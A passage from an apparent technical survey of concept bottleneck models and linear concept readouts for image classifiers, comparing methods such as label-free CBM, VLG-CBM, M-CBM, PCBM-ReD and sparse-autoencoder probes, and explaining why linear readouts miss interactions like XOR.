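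The accuracy gap is largest on CIFAR-100, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the 170 concepts are too coarse to separate its classes. So they tried a longer list of 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and used CLIP's text vectors as the concept vectors. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.0%.

### What the residual predictor restores

To recover the rest of the accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear layer, the residual predictor, which uses the activations $a$ directly:

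$$\text{class scores} = W c(x) + b + R\,a + b_r$$

They train $R$ and $b_r$ last, on the correct labels, and keep the concept weights fixed. ELUDE's second step is similar, but its remainder is trained to match the network's labels and has a limited rank, while $R$ can be any matrix.

That freedom makes the hybrid's accuracy almost uninformative about the concepts. The concept scores are themselves linear in the activations, $c(x) = Va$, so the class scores are

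$$(WV + R)\,a + b + b_r$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the activations. For any linear head $H$, setting $R = H - WV$ reproduces the head's weights exactly, whatever concepts the matrix $V$ contains. A list of irrelevant concepts could therefore reach the original accuracy too.

Suppose the concepts give a photograph of a tulip a score of 2.0 for "rose" and 1.5 for "tulip", and the residual predictor adds 0.1 and 1.2. The hybrid correctly predicts "tulip", by 2.7 to 2.1. A list of the concepts that contributed to "tulip" would be arithmetically correct, but the concept scores alone would have led to "rose".

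Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual predictor changes the label only when the concepts give the wrong answer, and hardly affects confident predictions. But on CIFAR-100 the concepts alone are wrong for 48% of images. Adding the residual predictor raises accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, so it must change the label for at least 16% of all images. The researchers note that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest limiting it explicitly. Removing it leaves the concept weights unchanged, so it is easy to report accuracy both with and without it.

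### Concepts from a language model

In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) avoid labelling concepts by hand. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts that CLIP barely detects in the training images, and concepts too similar to a class name. A "tulip" concept, for example, would make the explanation of "tulip" circular.

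Unlike the CLIP-based version of the post-hoc bottleneck, this method works with any image network. CLIP only supplies the training target. Let $q_i$ be the list of scores for concept $i$ over all training images, computed as a linear function of the network's activations, and let $p_i$ be the list of CLIP's similarities between the same images and the concept's name. Oikarinen and colleagues shift and scale both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then maximise

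$$\mathrm{sim}(p_i, q_i) = \frac{q_i^3 \cdot p_i^3}{\lVert q_i^3 \rVert\,\lVert p_i^3 \rVert}$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. An image three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27 and an image one standard deviation above becomes 1, so the images that show a concept most clearly dominate the comparison. Concepts that score below 0.45 on new images are dropped from the list.

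An elastic-net layer then predicts the correct labels with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. For ImageNet, this is about 0.7% of all possible weights. To measure how much sparsity alone reduces accuracy, Oikarinen and colleagues also trained an equally sparse layer directly on the network's unnamed activations.

| Images | What the network was trained on | Concepts | Original | Sparse layer on activations | Sparse layer on concepts |
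|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Captioned images (CLIP) | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Captioned images (CLIP) | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| CUB | CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

How much a sparse layer loses seems to depend on whether the network was trained for the task. On CUB and ImageNet, where it was, a sparse layer on the activations loses less than two points, probably because training arranged the activations around the classes. On the other three datasets, it loses between 6 and 12 points, and a sparse layer on the concept scores recovers about half of that loss or more. A concept such as "has petals" combines many activations into one number, so one weight on the concept can replace many weights on individual activations.

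For those three image sets, the "original" is itself a linear layer newly trained on a general-purpose network's activations. Comparing it with the readout shows how much accuracy is lost by using concepts, but there is no previously trained classifier whose decisions the readout could explain.

Different papers can report different baseline accuracies for the same network. Oikarinen and colleagues state that they use the same bird network as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but they report its accuracy as 76.7%, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2%. It is therefore safer to compare a readout's accuracy with the original network's accuracy from the same paper.

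### Fewer concepts per decision

Thirty weights per class are still a lot for a person to check. Showing only the largest ones doesn't solve the problem, as Srivastava and colleagues found when they kept the five largest weights per class in a label-free bird readout and set the rest to zero. This changed 49.2% of its decisions. They recommend training with a low limit from the start, and measure sparsity by the number of effective concepts, the average number of nonzero weights per class:

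$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\beta_{ki} \neq 0]$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of concepts and $\beta_{ki}$ the weight of concept $i$ for class $k$. To reach a target NEC, they gradually relax the sparsity penalty until the NEC is close to the target, then remove the smallest weights until it matches exactly. A low NEC also limits leakage, since a linear layer with enough concept scores can reproduce the original head even when the scores come from random directions (see "High accuracy from meaningless concepts").

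Under this limit, the label-free method loses much more accuracy. With an NEC of 5, it scores 53.5% on CUB and 60.3% on ImageNet, compared with 74.3% and 72.0% at 25 to 35 weights per class.

Srivastava and colleagues suspected that poor concept scores were part of the problem, because the label-free lists include things that can't be seen, such as "loud music". In their method, VLG-CBM, a language model proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector tries to draw a box around each concept in that class's training images. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence exceeds 0.15. The concept layer learns from these labels, partly on images cropped to the boxes, and a sparse linear layer then predicts the class. When they checked the detector against human labels for CUB, it found 97% of the concepts that were present, but only 72% of its detections were correct.

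With an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet. Allowing more concepts hardly helped. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, accuracy was 75.8% on CUB and 74.0% on ImageNet. This is suspicious because extra concepts should normally add information.

The explanation probably lies in how the concepts were labelled. The detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If "large conical bill" is on the list for just one species, the concept layer learns to give a high score to that species and a low score to every other bird, including those with large conical bills. The concept is then little more than the species under another name. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, removed this shortcut by having the detector look for every concept in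 every image. Accuracy on CUB fell to 69.1% with about five concepts per decision and averaged 72.3% over the same range of limits, so extra concepts helped again. (With the original labels, even random words did about as well as the network, which "High accuracy from meaningless concepts" discusses.)

De Santis and colleagues also object to counting weights. Pineapples may appear peeled in one photograph and growing in a field in another, so the pineapple class may need many concepts even if each photograph needs only a few. They therefore count the concepts that contribute to each decision. For one image and class, they multiply each concept score by its weight, take absolute values, and count how many of the largest are needed to reach 95% of the total. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of this count over images and classes.

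Suppose a class has eight nonzero weights, and in one photograph the contributions are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and four of 0.1, which add up to 10. The three largest add up to 9 and the fourth brings the sum to 9.6, so four of the eight concepts are needed to reach 95% of the total. The other four can still matter in a close decision. If the class beats its rival by 0.3, removing their combined contribution of 0.4 could reverse the result.

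De Santis and colleagues' own bottleneck, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network being explained. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in the network's activations, and GPT-4.1 names each pattern after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that do not. Because the name is only a guess, GPT-4.1 then checks up to about 1,000 images for the named concept, and they train a new concept layer on its answers instead of using the autoencoder's output as the concept score. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or around $420 for ImageNet.

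Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, switch concepts on or off separately for each image:

$$\hat{s}_k(x) = \sum_{i} \beta_{ki}\, z_i(x)\, c_i(x)$$

The concept scores $c_i$ are CLIP similarities, and each switch $z_i$ is 0 or 1. A second set of trained weights turns CLIP's full image vector into the probability that each switch is on. For the average image, about 45 of 211 concepts are on in CUB, and about 384 of 4,505 (8.5%) are on in ImageNet.

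Switching off most of the concepts raised accuracy on CUB from 64.7% to 72.3%. The switches may reduce overfitting, but they can also carry information themselves. A concept that is on only for gulls helps to identify gulls even if its score is unrelated to them. The switches also make the model nonlinear in the concept scores, for the same reason as the image-specific weights of Chen and colleagues.

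### Rebuilding the activations from concepts

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use a method called PCBM-ReD to keep as much of the original information as possible. They find patterns in CLIP's image vectors with a sparse autoencoder. One language model describes the images that activate each pattern, and another summarises the descriptions as candidate concepts and rates how visible and relevant they are. The researchers then build a list from the best candidates, each time adding the concept whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors.

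Each image vector $v$ then becomes a weighted sum of the concepts' text vectors $t_j$ plus a remainder $\epsilon$:

$$v = \sum_j w_j t_j + \epsilon$$

Gong and colleagues discard the remainder and train a linear layer on the sum. If $h_k$ is the layer's weight vector for class $k$, the score is

$$\hat{s}_k = \sum_j w_j\,(h_k \cdot t_j) + b_k$$

This is a linear readout with concept scores $w_j$ and weights $h_k \cdot t_j$. It resembles the factorisation of Zhang and colleagues, but uses text vectors to name the concepts and a newly trained layer in place of the original head.

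Across 11 image tasks, the readout averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's activations. Separately, Gong and colleagues tested the readout with CLIP's text vectors for the class names as untrained class weights. This version differs from CLIP only in using the reconstructed image vector, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on any task. This test comes closer to measuring fidelity, but it still compares accuracies instead of the labels predicted for each image.

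The explanations are very long. Gong and colleagues' settings allow at least 650 nonzero concept scores per image, although they describe the decomposition as using only a few key concepts. The image vectors have 768 dimensions in the version of CLIP they mainly used, and any 768 linearly independent vectors can rebuild such a vector exactly, regardless of which concepts they are named after. The high accuracy is therefore close to guaranteed. A person who sees the three largest contributions sees only three terms of a sum of at least 650. Much shorter lists might be enough, since average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB almost levelled off at 300 concepts and was reasonable even with 50.

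The table compares these recent readouts on similar tasks. The two skin tasks use different test photographs.

| Images | Readout | Concepts | Sparsity | Original | Readout accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | VLG-CBM (2024) | – | 5 weights per class | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| CUB | M-CBM (2026) | 278 | 5 contributing | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| CUB | PCBM-ReD (2026) | at least 650 | at least 650 per image | 84.5% | 84.8% |
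| ImageNet | VLG-CBM (2024) | – | 5 weights per class | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | M-CBM (2026) | 2,648 | 5 contributing | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | PCBM-ReD (2026) | at least 650 | at least 650 per image | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Skin lesions | M-CBM (2026) | 73 | 5 contributing | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| Skin lesions | PCBM-ReD (2026) | at least 650 | at least 650 per image | 83.2% | 81.4% |

Excluding VLG-CBM because of its labels, a readout with about five concepts per decision lowers accuracy by three to seven points, and one with hundreds lowers it by less than two. M-CBM recovers part of the loss when it can use more concepts per decision. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, its accuracy was 74.2% on CUB, 73.6% on ImageNet and 75.5% on skin lesions.

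*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern at an NEC of about 30. The original network was the most accurate on every dataset, a sparse layer on its activations did poorly, and the best concept readouts fell in between.

### Using the original's outputs in training

Two methods from 2026 use the original model's outputs, although both still train the readout on the correct labels. A linear concept layer followed by a linear class layer is equivalent to a single linear layer on the activations, so *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept layer with a small nonlinear network. It trains this network to predict the similarity scores that a vision-language model such as CLIP assigns to each pair of image and concept.

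To make up for the lost accuracy, an added term in the training objective moves the readout's class scores towards those of an ordinary linear classifier on the activations. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. On Places365, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3%. These results don't include the readout's agreement with the ordinary classifier either, so it is unclear whether the readout became more like that classifier or only more accurate.

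The source of the concept scores mattered more. With the same image network and training, accuracy on the ImageNet subset ranged from 85.6% to 90.1% depending on which of four vision-language models supplied the similarities. Some of the gap between a readout and its original may therefore come from poor concept detectors rather than missing concepts.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, use the original to choose the concepts. Their candidates are the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the original, or teacher, can be a nonlinear head. In each round, they fit the teacher's outputs $Y$ by least squares from the scores $C$ of the concepts chosen so far and a constant, which leaves a residual $R = Y - \hat{Y}$. They look at the inputs with the largest residuals, find the image patches or words that influence the teacher but not the current readout, and collect the features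 that are active there. From a shortlist of these, they add the feature with the highest

$$\frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

where $c_j$ lists the feature's scores over all inputs. This favours features whose scores rise and fall with what the readout is missing.

Stammer and colleagues track progress with the explained variance, $1 - \mathrm{Var}(R)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which is the R-squared between the least-squares fit and the teacher. This measures the fit's fidelity to the teacher, but it doesn't apply to the finished readout, because those weights come from a last round of training on the correct labels. The readouts matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that need no concept labels.

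The last round of training also lets the readout use fewer concepts for easy inputs. This round repeatedly cuts off the list of concepts at a random point, so the readout learns to predict from the first few alone. For a new input, the readout adds concepts in order and stops once the prediction's confidence is high enough.

### Classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features

Several of these methods take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, which needs no concept labels. It turns the activations $a$ into a longer list of features $z$ and then reconstructs the activations from them:

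$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most features to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, like an unnamed concept vector. Some versions keep only the $k$ largest features and set the rest to zero.

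If these features are a good vocabulary for the network, a linear classifier should do about as well with them as with the raw activations. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested this on ImageNet in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, using three image networks and eight times as many features as activations. They also ran the classifiers on four altered test sets with the same classes: new photographs, sketches, unusually hard photographs, and artistic renditions. The last two columns show the average results on these four sets.

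| Network | ImageNet, activations | ImageNet, features | Altered sets, activations | Altered sets, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 83.8% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 81.9% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| ResNet | 80.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 29.4% |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the features preserve nearly all the information the classifier needs, and they improve accuracy for two networks. On altered images, accuracy improved in only 5 of the 12 comparisons and the average fell for all three networks, although Olson and colleagues conclude that the features generalise better to such images. The largest drop was for DINOv2 on artistic renditions, from 75.2% to 66.3%. The autoencoders learned from ImageNet photographs, so they may have discarded information that matters only for drawings and paintings.

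The gains on ImageNet don't show that the features are better concepts. Because of the ReLU, a linear classifier on the features is a nonlinear function of the activations, and for DINOv2 it has 12,288 inputs instead of 1,536. Olson and colleagues used the same training settings for every classifier, and acknowledge that more tuning might improve the results for raw activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports accurate classifiers on both features and raw activations in a 100-class task. Accuracy was above 90% in every case for the network BLIP and in 18 of 19 cases for DINOv3, and mostly above 85% for CLIP.

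In language models, the comparison is harder because the network produces separate activations for every token. A classifier that receives only the last token's activations may miss a word near the beginning. Autoencoder features are usually zero, so each feature's maximum over all tokens is a simple record of whether it occurred anywhere in the text. If an analyst compares these maxima with the last token's raw activations, the classifier that uses the features receives information from more of the text.

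The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) examines this problem in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the main study of the question, which used the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Autoencoder features pooled over many tokens seemed to have an advantage, but the advantage shrank when the classifier on raw activations also combined all the tokens, using a learned weighted average. The survey describes the gains from autoencoder features in general-purpose classification as limited. It warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, since the studies also differ in their choice of features and classifiers.

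The choice of task affects how much such a comparison can reveal. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, every score for detecting spam is between 0.995 and 0.999, so no method scores much higher than another. For hate speech, the scores range from 0.612 to 0.812.

A classifier on thousands of features is no easier to interpret than the original head, so accuracy with a small number of features is more relevant to a concept readout. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable test for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. The test fits a logistic regression to the 1, 20 or 100 features whose activity is most informative about the class, with 20 randomly chosen active features as a baseline. The baseline shows whether the selected features predict the class better than a random set would.

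Even if a classifier is accurate and sparse, its features may not be the right ones. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* points out that small changes in an autoencoder's size, sparsity or random starting values can produce very different features that reconstruct the activations about equally well. Two analysts could therefore build equally accurate classifiers from the same network and explain the same decision with different features. The paper proposes a partial check using labelled concepts, which tests whether a few features, added together with positive weights, can reproduce the concept vector for a property such as "striped". If an autoencoder recovers none of the expected concepts, there is reason to doubt its other features. An autoencoder that passes may also have found real patterns that nobody has labelled.

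## Decisions in which concepts interact

A linear model gives each concept a fixed weight, whatever else is in the picture. Two concepts interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Sky, for instance, might count strongly towards "outdoor" in most photographs but hardly at all when there is also a ceiling. How much worse a linear model does by ignoring interactions depends on the decision rule it approximates and on the measure of success.

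### AND and XOR

If two concepts $a$ and $b$, each scored 1 or 0, occur independently and each appears in half of all inputs, their four combinations are equally common. A network might follow the rule AND, which requires both concepts, or XOR ("exclusive or"), which requires exactly one. The table shows each rule and the weighted sum that approximates it with the smallest average squared error.

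| $a$ | $b$ | AND | Best sum: $0.5a + 0.5b - 0.25$ | XOR | Best sum: $0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

For AND, every score from the linear model is off by 0.25, so the average squared error is 1/16. The variance of AND is 3/16, so R-squared is only 2/3, even though a cut-off at 0.5 reproduces every decision.

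For XOR, the best sum gives both concepts a weight of zero, and the R-squared is 0. No weighted sum $s$ can get all four decisions right, because every such sum satisfies

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

XOR answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. To reproduce it, a linear classifier would have to score both "yes" cases above the cut-off and both "no" cases below it, which is impossible because the two pairs of scores have the same sum. The best it can do is match XOR in three of the four cases (75% agreement), for example by answering "yes" if at least one concept is present.

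Both results follow from one formula. Any function of two yes-or-no concepts equals a weighted sum plus a multiple $\gamma$ of the product $ab$, where

$$\gamma = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

When the four combinations are equally common, the best sum has an average squared error of $\gamma^2/16$. For AND, $\gamma$ is 1, so the error is 1/16. For XOR, $\gamma$ is −2, so the error is 1/4, which is the whole variance of XOR.

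For XOR, the readout with the higher R-squared again has the lower agreement. The sum $0.5a + 0.5b + 0.25$, with a cut-off at 0.5, gets 75% of the decisions right but has an R-squared of −0.75, while the constant 0.5 has an R-squared of 0 but can match only half the decisions. Least squares and logistic regression both produce the constant, because they give the two concepts zero weight here.

All these figures depend on which combinations of concepts occur in the test inputs. If no test input contains both concepts, XOR equals $a + b$ and a linear readout looks perfect, even though it fails on inputs that contain both.

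### Rules with more than two concepts

*Cause and Effect* gives the example of a diagnosis that requires symptoms A and B, or C and D, but not a mixed pair such as A and C. No weighted sum can express this rule exactly, but $2A + 2B + C + D$ with a cut-off at 3.5 is right for 15 of the 16 combinations of symptoms. It is wrong for every patient who has only C and D, and a high overall agreement would hide this.

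Yeh and colleagues extend XOR to $m$ concepts. The output is 1 if an odd number of them are present, so changing any one concept flips the answer. If the analyst knows all $m$ concepts, completeness is 1. If one is missing, completeness is 0, because the others leave the answer at 50:50. A weighted sum has an R-squared of 0 even with the complete set, and for independent, equally likely concepts its highest possible agreement is

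$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^m}\binom{m-1}{\lfloor (m-1)/2 \rfloor}$$

| Rule | Best R-squared | Best agreement | Agreement of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 2 concepts | 0.67 | 100% | 75% |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | 0.57 | 94% | 56% |
| XOR of 2 concepts | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| XOR of 10 concepts | 0 | 62% | 50% |

A ten-way XOR is an extreme case, and few visual categories are likely to work that way. Counting is a more ordinary example. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2025) lists it with XOR among the tasks that a linear layer can't solve. A weighted sum with a cut-off can express "at least three of these five concepts", but it can't express "exactly three".

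### Concepts without a single direction

In these examples the concept scores are perfect, but a weighted sum of them can't express the rule. The approximation can also fail when a weighted sum would express the decision but a linear detector can't find one of the concepts.

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart. To make the example numerical, suppose the network has two activations, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head that scores the animals, in that order, as $a_1 + a_2$, $-a_1 - a_2$, $a_1 - a_2$ and $-a_1 + a_2$ identifies all four. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so a linear detector for "striped" gets at most three of the four right. Given correct labels for "striped" and "big cat", a weighted sum would identify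 every animal.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves that a single neuron can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't meet the convex hull of the other examples. The convex hull of a set of examples is the smallest region without dents that contains them. In the animal example, the two hulls are the diagonals of the square, which cross in the middle. Several neurons can do better, since one can exclude the lions and another the cows.

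Some concepts may follow curves. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a weaker form of the idea that concepts are directions, in which activations are sums of several shapes, only some of which are straight rays. *MAxBench* (2026) includes methods that fit curves to concepts, though so far these work only for ordered concepts such as days and years. A linear detector can still work for some concepts that lie on a curve. If the seven days of the week lay on a circle, a straight line could separate Monday, or Saturday and Sunday together, from the other days, but it could not separate Monday and Thursday from the rest.

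*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear detector can be accurate even when changing the concept doesn't move activations in a consistent direction. A classifier might separate pictures of two objects from pictures of three, although going from two to three moves the activations one way for apples and another way for cars. This inconsistency matters if someone changes an activation along the concept vector and expects the concept to change with it, but not if the readout is only used for prediction.

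*Cause and Effect* tested linear detectors on a network with a known shortcut. The researchers printed the word "dog" on every dog photograph and "cat" on every cat photograph, at random angles and sizes, and trained an AlexNet on them. They looked for the "cat" caption in the network's third layer. By design, a photograph shows a dog exactly when this caption is absent. A nonlinear detector recovered both halves of this relation, with scores of 78% and 89% on a scale where 50% means no relation. A linear detector gave about the same score for all four relations they tested, so the designed one didn't stand out.

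The nonlinear detector started from the classifier's weights, which could make the detector and classifier agree too easily. However, the method found no relation in a second network whose captions were random. The result is for an early layer, where a linear detector would have to recognise a rotated word from simple features.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared detectors at several depths, in networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. They replace the concept vector with a region. From 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, they compute

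$$\rho(h) = \text{average similarity of } h \text{ to the examples with the concept} \;-\; \text{average similarity to those without}$$

where $h$ is a vector of activations and similarity falls with distance. The concept is present where $\rho$ is positive, which can include several separate clusters, such as tigers and zebras. In practice they use a support vector classifier, which does much the same with fewer stored examples. On new inputs it was substantially more accurate than a linear detector, and the advantage was greatest in the deepest layers.

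They also compared the share of each class that falls inside each concept's region with the share that human labels say has the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. Kim and colleagues measure the share of a class for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. The correlations for that measure were lower, at 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52, and it linked American crows to yellow wings, for example. The comparison favours the region-based measure, because any accurate concept detector would reproduce the human shares, even for a concept the network does not use.

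Regions provide no vector to compare with the head's weights, so an analyst can't decompose the final layer into regions. Membership in a region can still serve as a concept score in a linear readout.

### Product terms

The most direct way to represent interactions is to add them to the sum:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i c_i(x) + \sum_{i<j} \gamma_{ij}\, c_i(x)\, c_j(x)$$

This represents XOR exactly, as $a + b - 2ab$. It could also help with the bedroom that has sky in the window, which scored 0.55 for "outdoor" from sky and floor alone. A weight of −1 on "sky and floor together" would lower the score to −0.45 and correct the label, but it would also lower the score for a tiled terrace under an open sky.

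The number of terms grows quickly when interactions are included. The 112 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues used for scenes form 6,216 pairs and 227,920 triples. The pairs and single concepts together would need over 100,000 weights for 16 types of scene, but there were only 11,839 training images. Interaction terms are also more exposed to errors in the concept scores, because each term depends on several scores. If two detectors are each right 90% of the time, independently, both are right only 81% of the time. Finally, a concept no longer has a single weight to report. In $a + b - 2ab$, for example, the effect of $a$ is +1 without $b$ and −1 with it.

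Pairwise terms may not be enough either. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of network encode strong interactions of low order (below about a tenth of the number of input variables) and high order (above nine tenths), but much weaker ones in between. Pairwise terms would miss the high-order interactions. However, these are interactions between pieces of the input, which may not correspond to interactions between concepts. A concept such as a bed covers many patches of an image, so a high-order interaction between patches may be a single concept.

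### Nonlinear readouts

An analyst can also replace the sum with a more flexible model. *Cause and Effect* trains a decision tree to predict the network's label from the concept detectors' outputs, and *SurroCBM* (2023) does the same with soft decision trees. A tree that checks $a$ and then $b$ reproduces XOR with four end points, and each path is a rule a person can read. But an XOR of ten concepts needs 1,024 end points. A tree grown one split at a time may not find even the two-concept rule, because after checking $a$ alone, the two labels are still equally common in each branch. For a real scene network, the tree for all classes was too long to print in the article.

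Turan and colleagues keep a nonlinear classifier but limit the concepts it receives. One network selects a few concepts that support the correct class, and another selects a few misleading ones. The classifier learns to answer correctly from the helpful concepts, and to either answer correctly or abstain from answering when given the misleading ones. A person then needs to check only a few concepts for each input, but still can't see how the classifier combines them.

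*Improving the Explain-Any-Concept by Introducing Nonlinearity to the Trainable Surrogate Model* (Zaval and Ozer, 2024) directly compares a linear surrogate with a nonlinear one. Explain Any Concept cuts an image into segments, such as a dog and a sofa, and hides different combinations of them to see how the network responds. It then trains a small surrogate for that image. A linear layer turns the list of visible segments into features, and the network's own final layer turns these into class probabilities. Zaval and Ozer added an activation function and another linear layer to the trainable part.

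The experiments used a ResNet-50 and 10,000 images from each of two collections. The insertion test adds image segments in order of estimated importance, and a higher score means the class probability rises sooner. The deletion test removes segments in that order, and a lower score is better.

| Surrogate | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | COCO, insertion | COCO, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
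| Linear | 84.04 | 23.56 | 83.87 | 17.31 |
| Nonlinear, tanh | 85.60 | 22.10 | 85.22 | 16.11 |
| Nonlinear, ReLU | 85.20 | 22.63 | 84.90 | 16.44 |
| Nonlinear, sigmoid | 83.57 | 24.43 | 83.61 | 17.82 |

The best version improves on the linear one by 1.2 to 1.6 points and takes 255 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 250. The sigmoid version is worse than the linear one in all four tests, so nonlinearity doesn't always help. The tests measure only whether the segments are in the right order of importance, not how closely either surrogate matches the network's probabilities.

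The method then summarises the surrogate with Shapley values, which average each segment's effect over the different orders in which the segments could be added. This can hide the interactions again. If the network computes the XOR of concepts $a$ and $b$ and both are present, adding $a$ changes the output by +1 when it comes before $b$ and by −1 when it comes after. Both concepts therefore have a Shapley value of 0, although removing either one would flip the decision.

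### Several simple models

Two linear models can together represent XOR if one handles the inputs without $a$, where the answer is $b$, and the other handles those with $a$, where the answer is $1 - b$. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, with a method called Route, Interpret, Repeat. A selector uses an input's concept scores to send it either to a simple model, called the expert, or to a residual network. The expert is trained to imitate the original network on the inputs it receives. The method then repeats these steps on the residual network, usually until the experts cover 90% of the inputs.

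Their experts are short logical formulas rather than weighted sums. For one species of warbler, grey legs appear only in one expert's formula and a solid belly pattern only in another's. The table compares the experts with a single post-hoc bottleneck that has either a linear layer or a logical formula on top. The figures are accuracies for birds and animals and, for the medical images, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one.

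| Images (network) | Original | One linear readout | One logical readout | Experts (share covered) | Experts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 (90%) | 0.84 |
| Birds (vision transformer) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 (95%) | 0.90 |
| Animals (ResNet) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 (91%) | 0.86 |
| Animals (vision transformer) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 (94%) | 0.94 |
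| Skin lesions, first collection | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 (90%) | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 (94%) | 0.82 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 (98%) | 0.86 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the original's performance, but the experts leave the hardest inputs to the residual. For the ResNet on birds, the two right-hand columns imply an accuracy of about 0.66 on the 10% of photographs that the residual handles. If the original were equally inaccurate on these, it would score about 0.90 on the rest, where the experts score 0.86. On all inputs, the experts and residual together do better than the single logical readout in five of seven cases and worse in the other two. The experts are trained on the original's outputs, but these figures don't measure how often they agree with the original.

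De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, apply the idea to weighted sums, using a fixed list of linear formulas that a person can read in full. They prove that enough of these formulas, called experts, can approximate any continuous function of the concepts. For a smooth function of $n$ concepts, their bound on the largest error with $M$ experts is proportional to $1/M^{2/n}$, and it is small even with few experts if the function is nearly linear. Halving the bound takes twice as many experts with two concepts, but 32 times as many with ten.

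Splitting the inputs among experts moves the interaction between concepts into the selector, which is a neural network. In the version with linear experts, the selector receives the raw input rather than the concept scores. It can therefore pass on information that the concepts lack, and the researchers report that using several experts makes up for incomplete concepts. This improves accuracy but weakens the claim that the concepts explain the decision, as do weights that change for every input.

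### Local linear fits

A linear model can also describe the network near a single input. For XOR, the sum $a + b$ correctly predicts the effect of adding either concept to an input that has neither. Similarly, $2 - a - b$ correctly predicts the effect of removing either concept from an input that has both. The weights have opposite signs in the two cases, and each formula fails when both concepts change.

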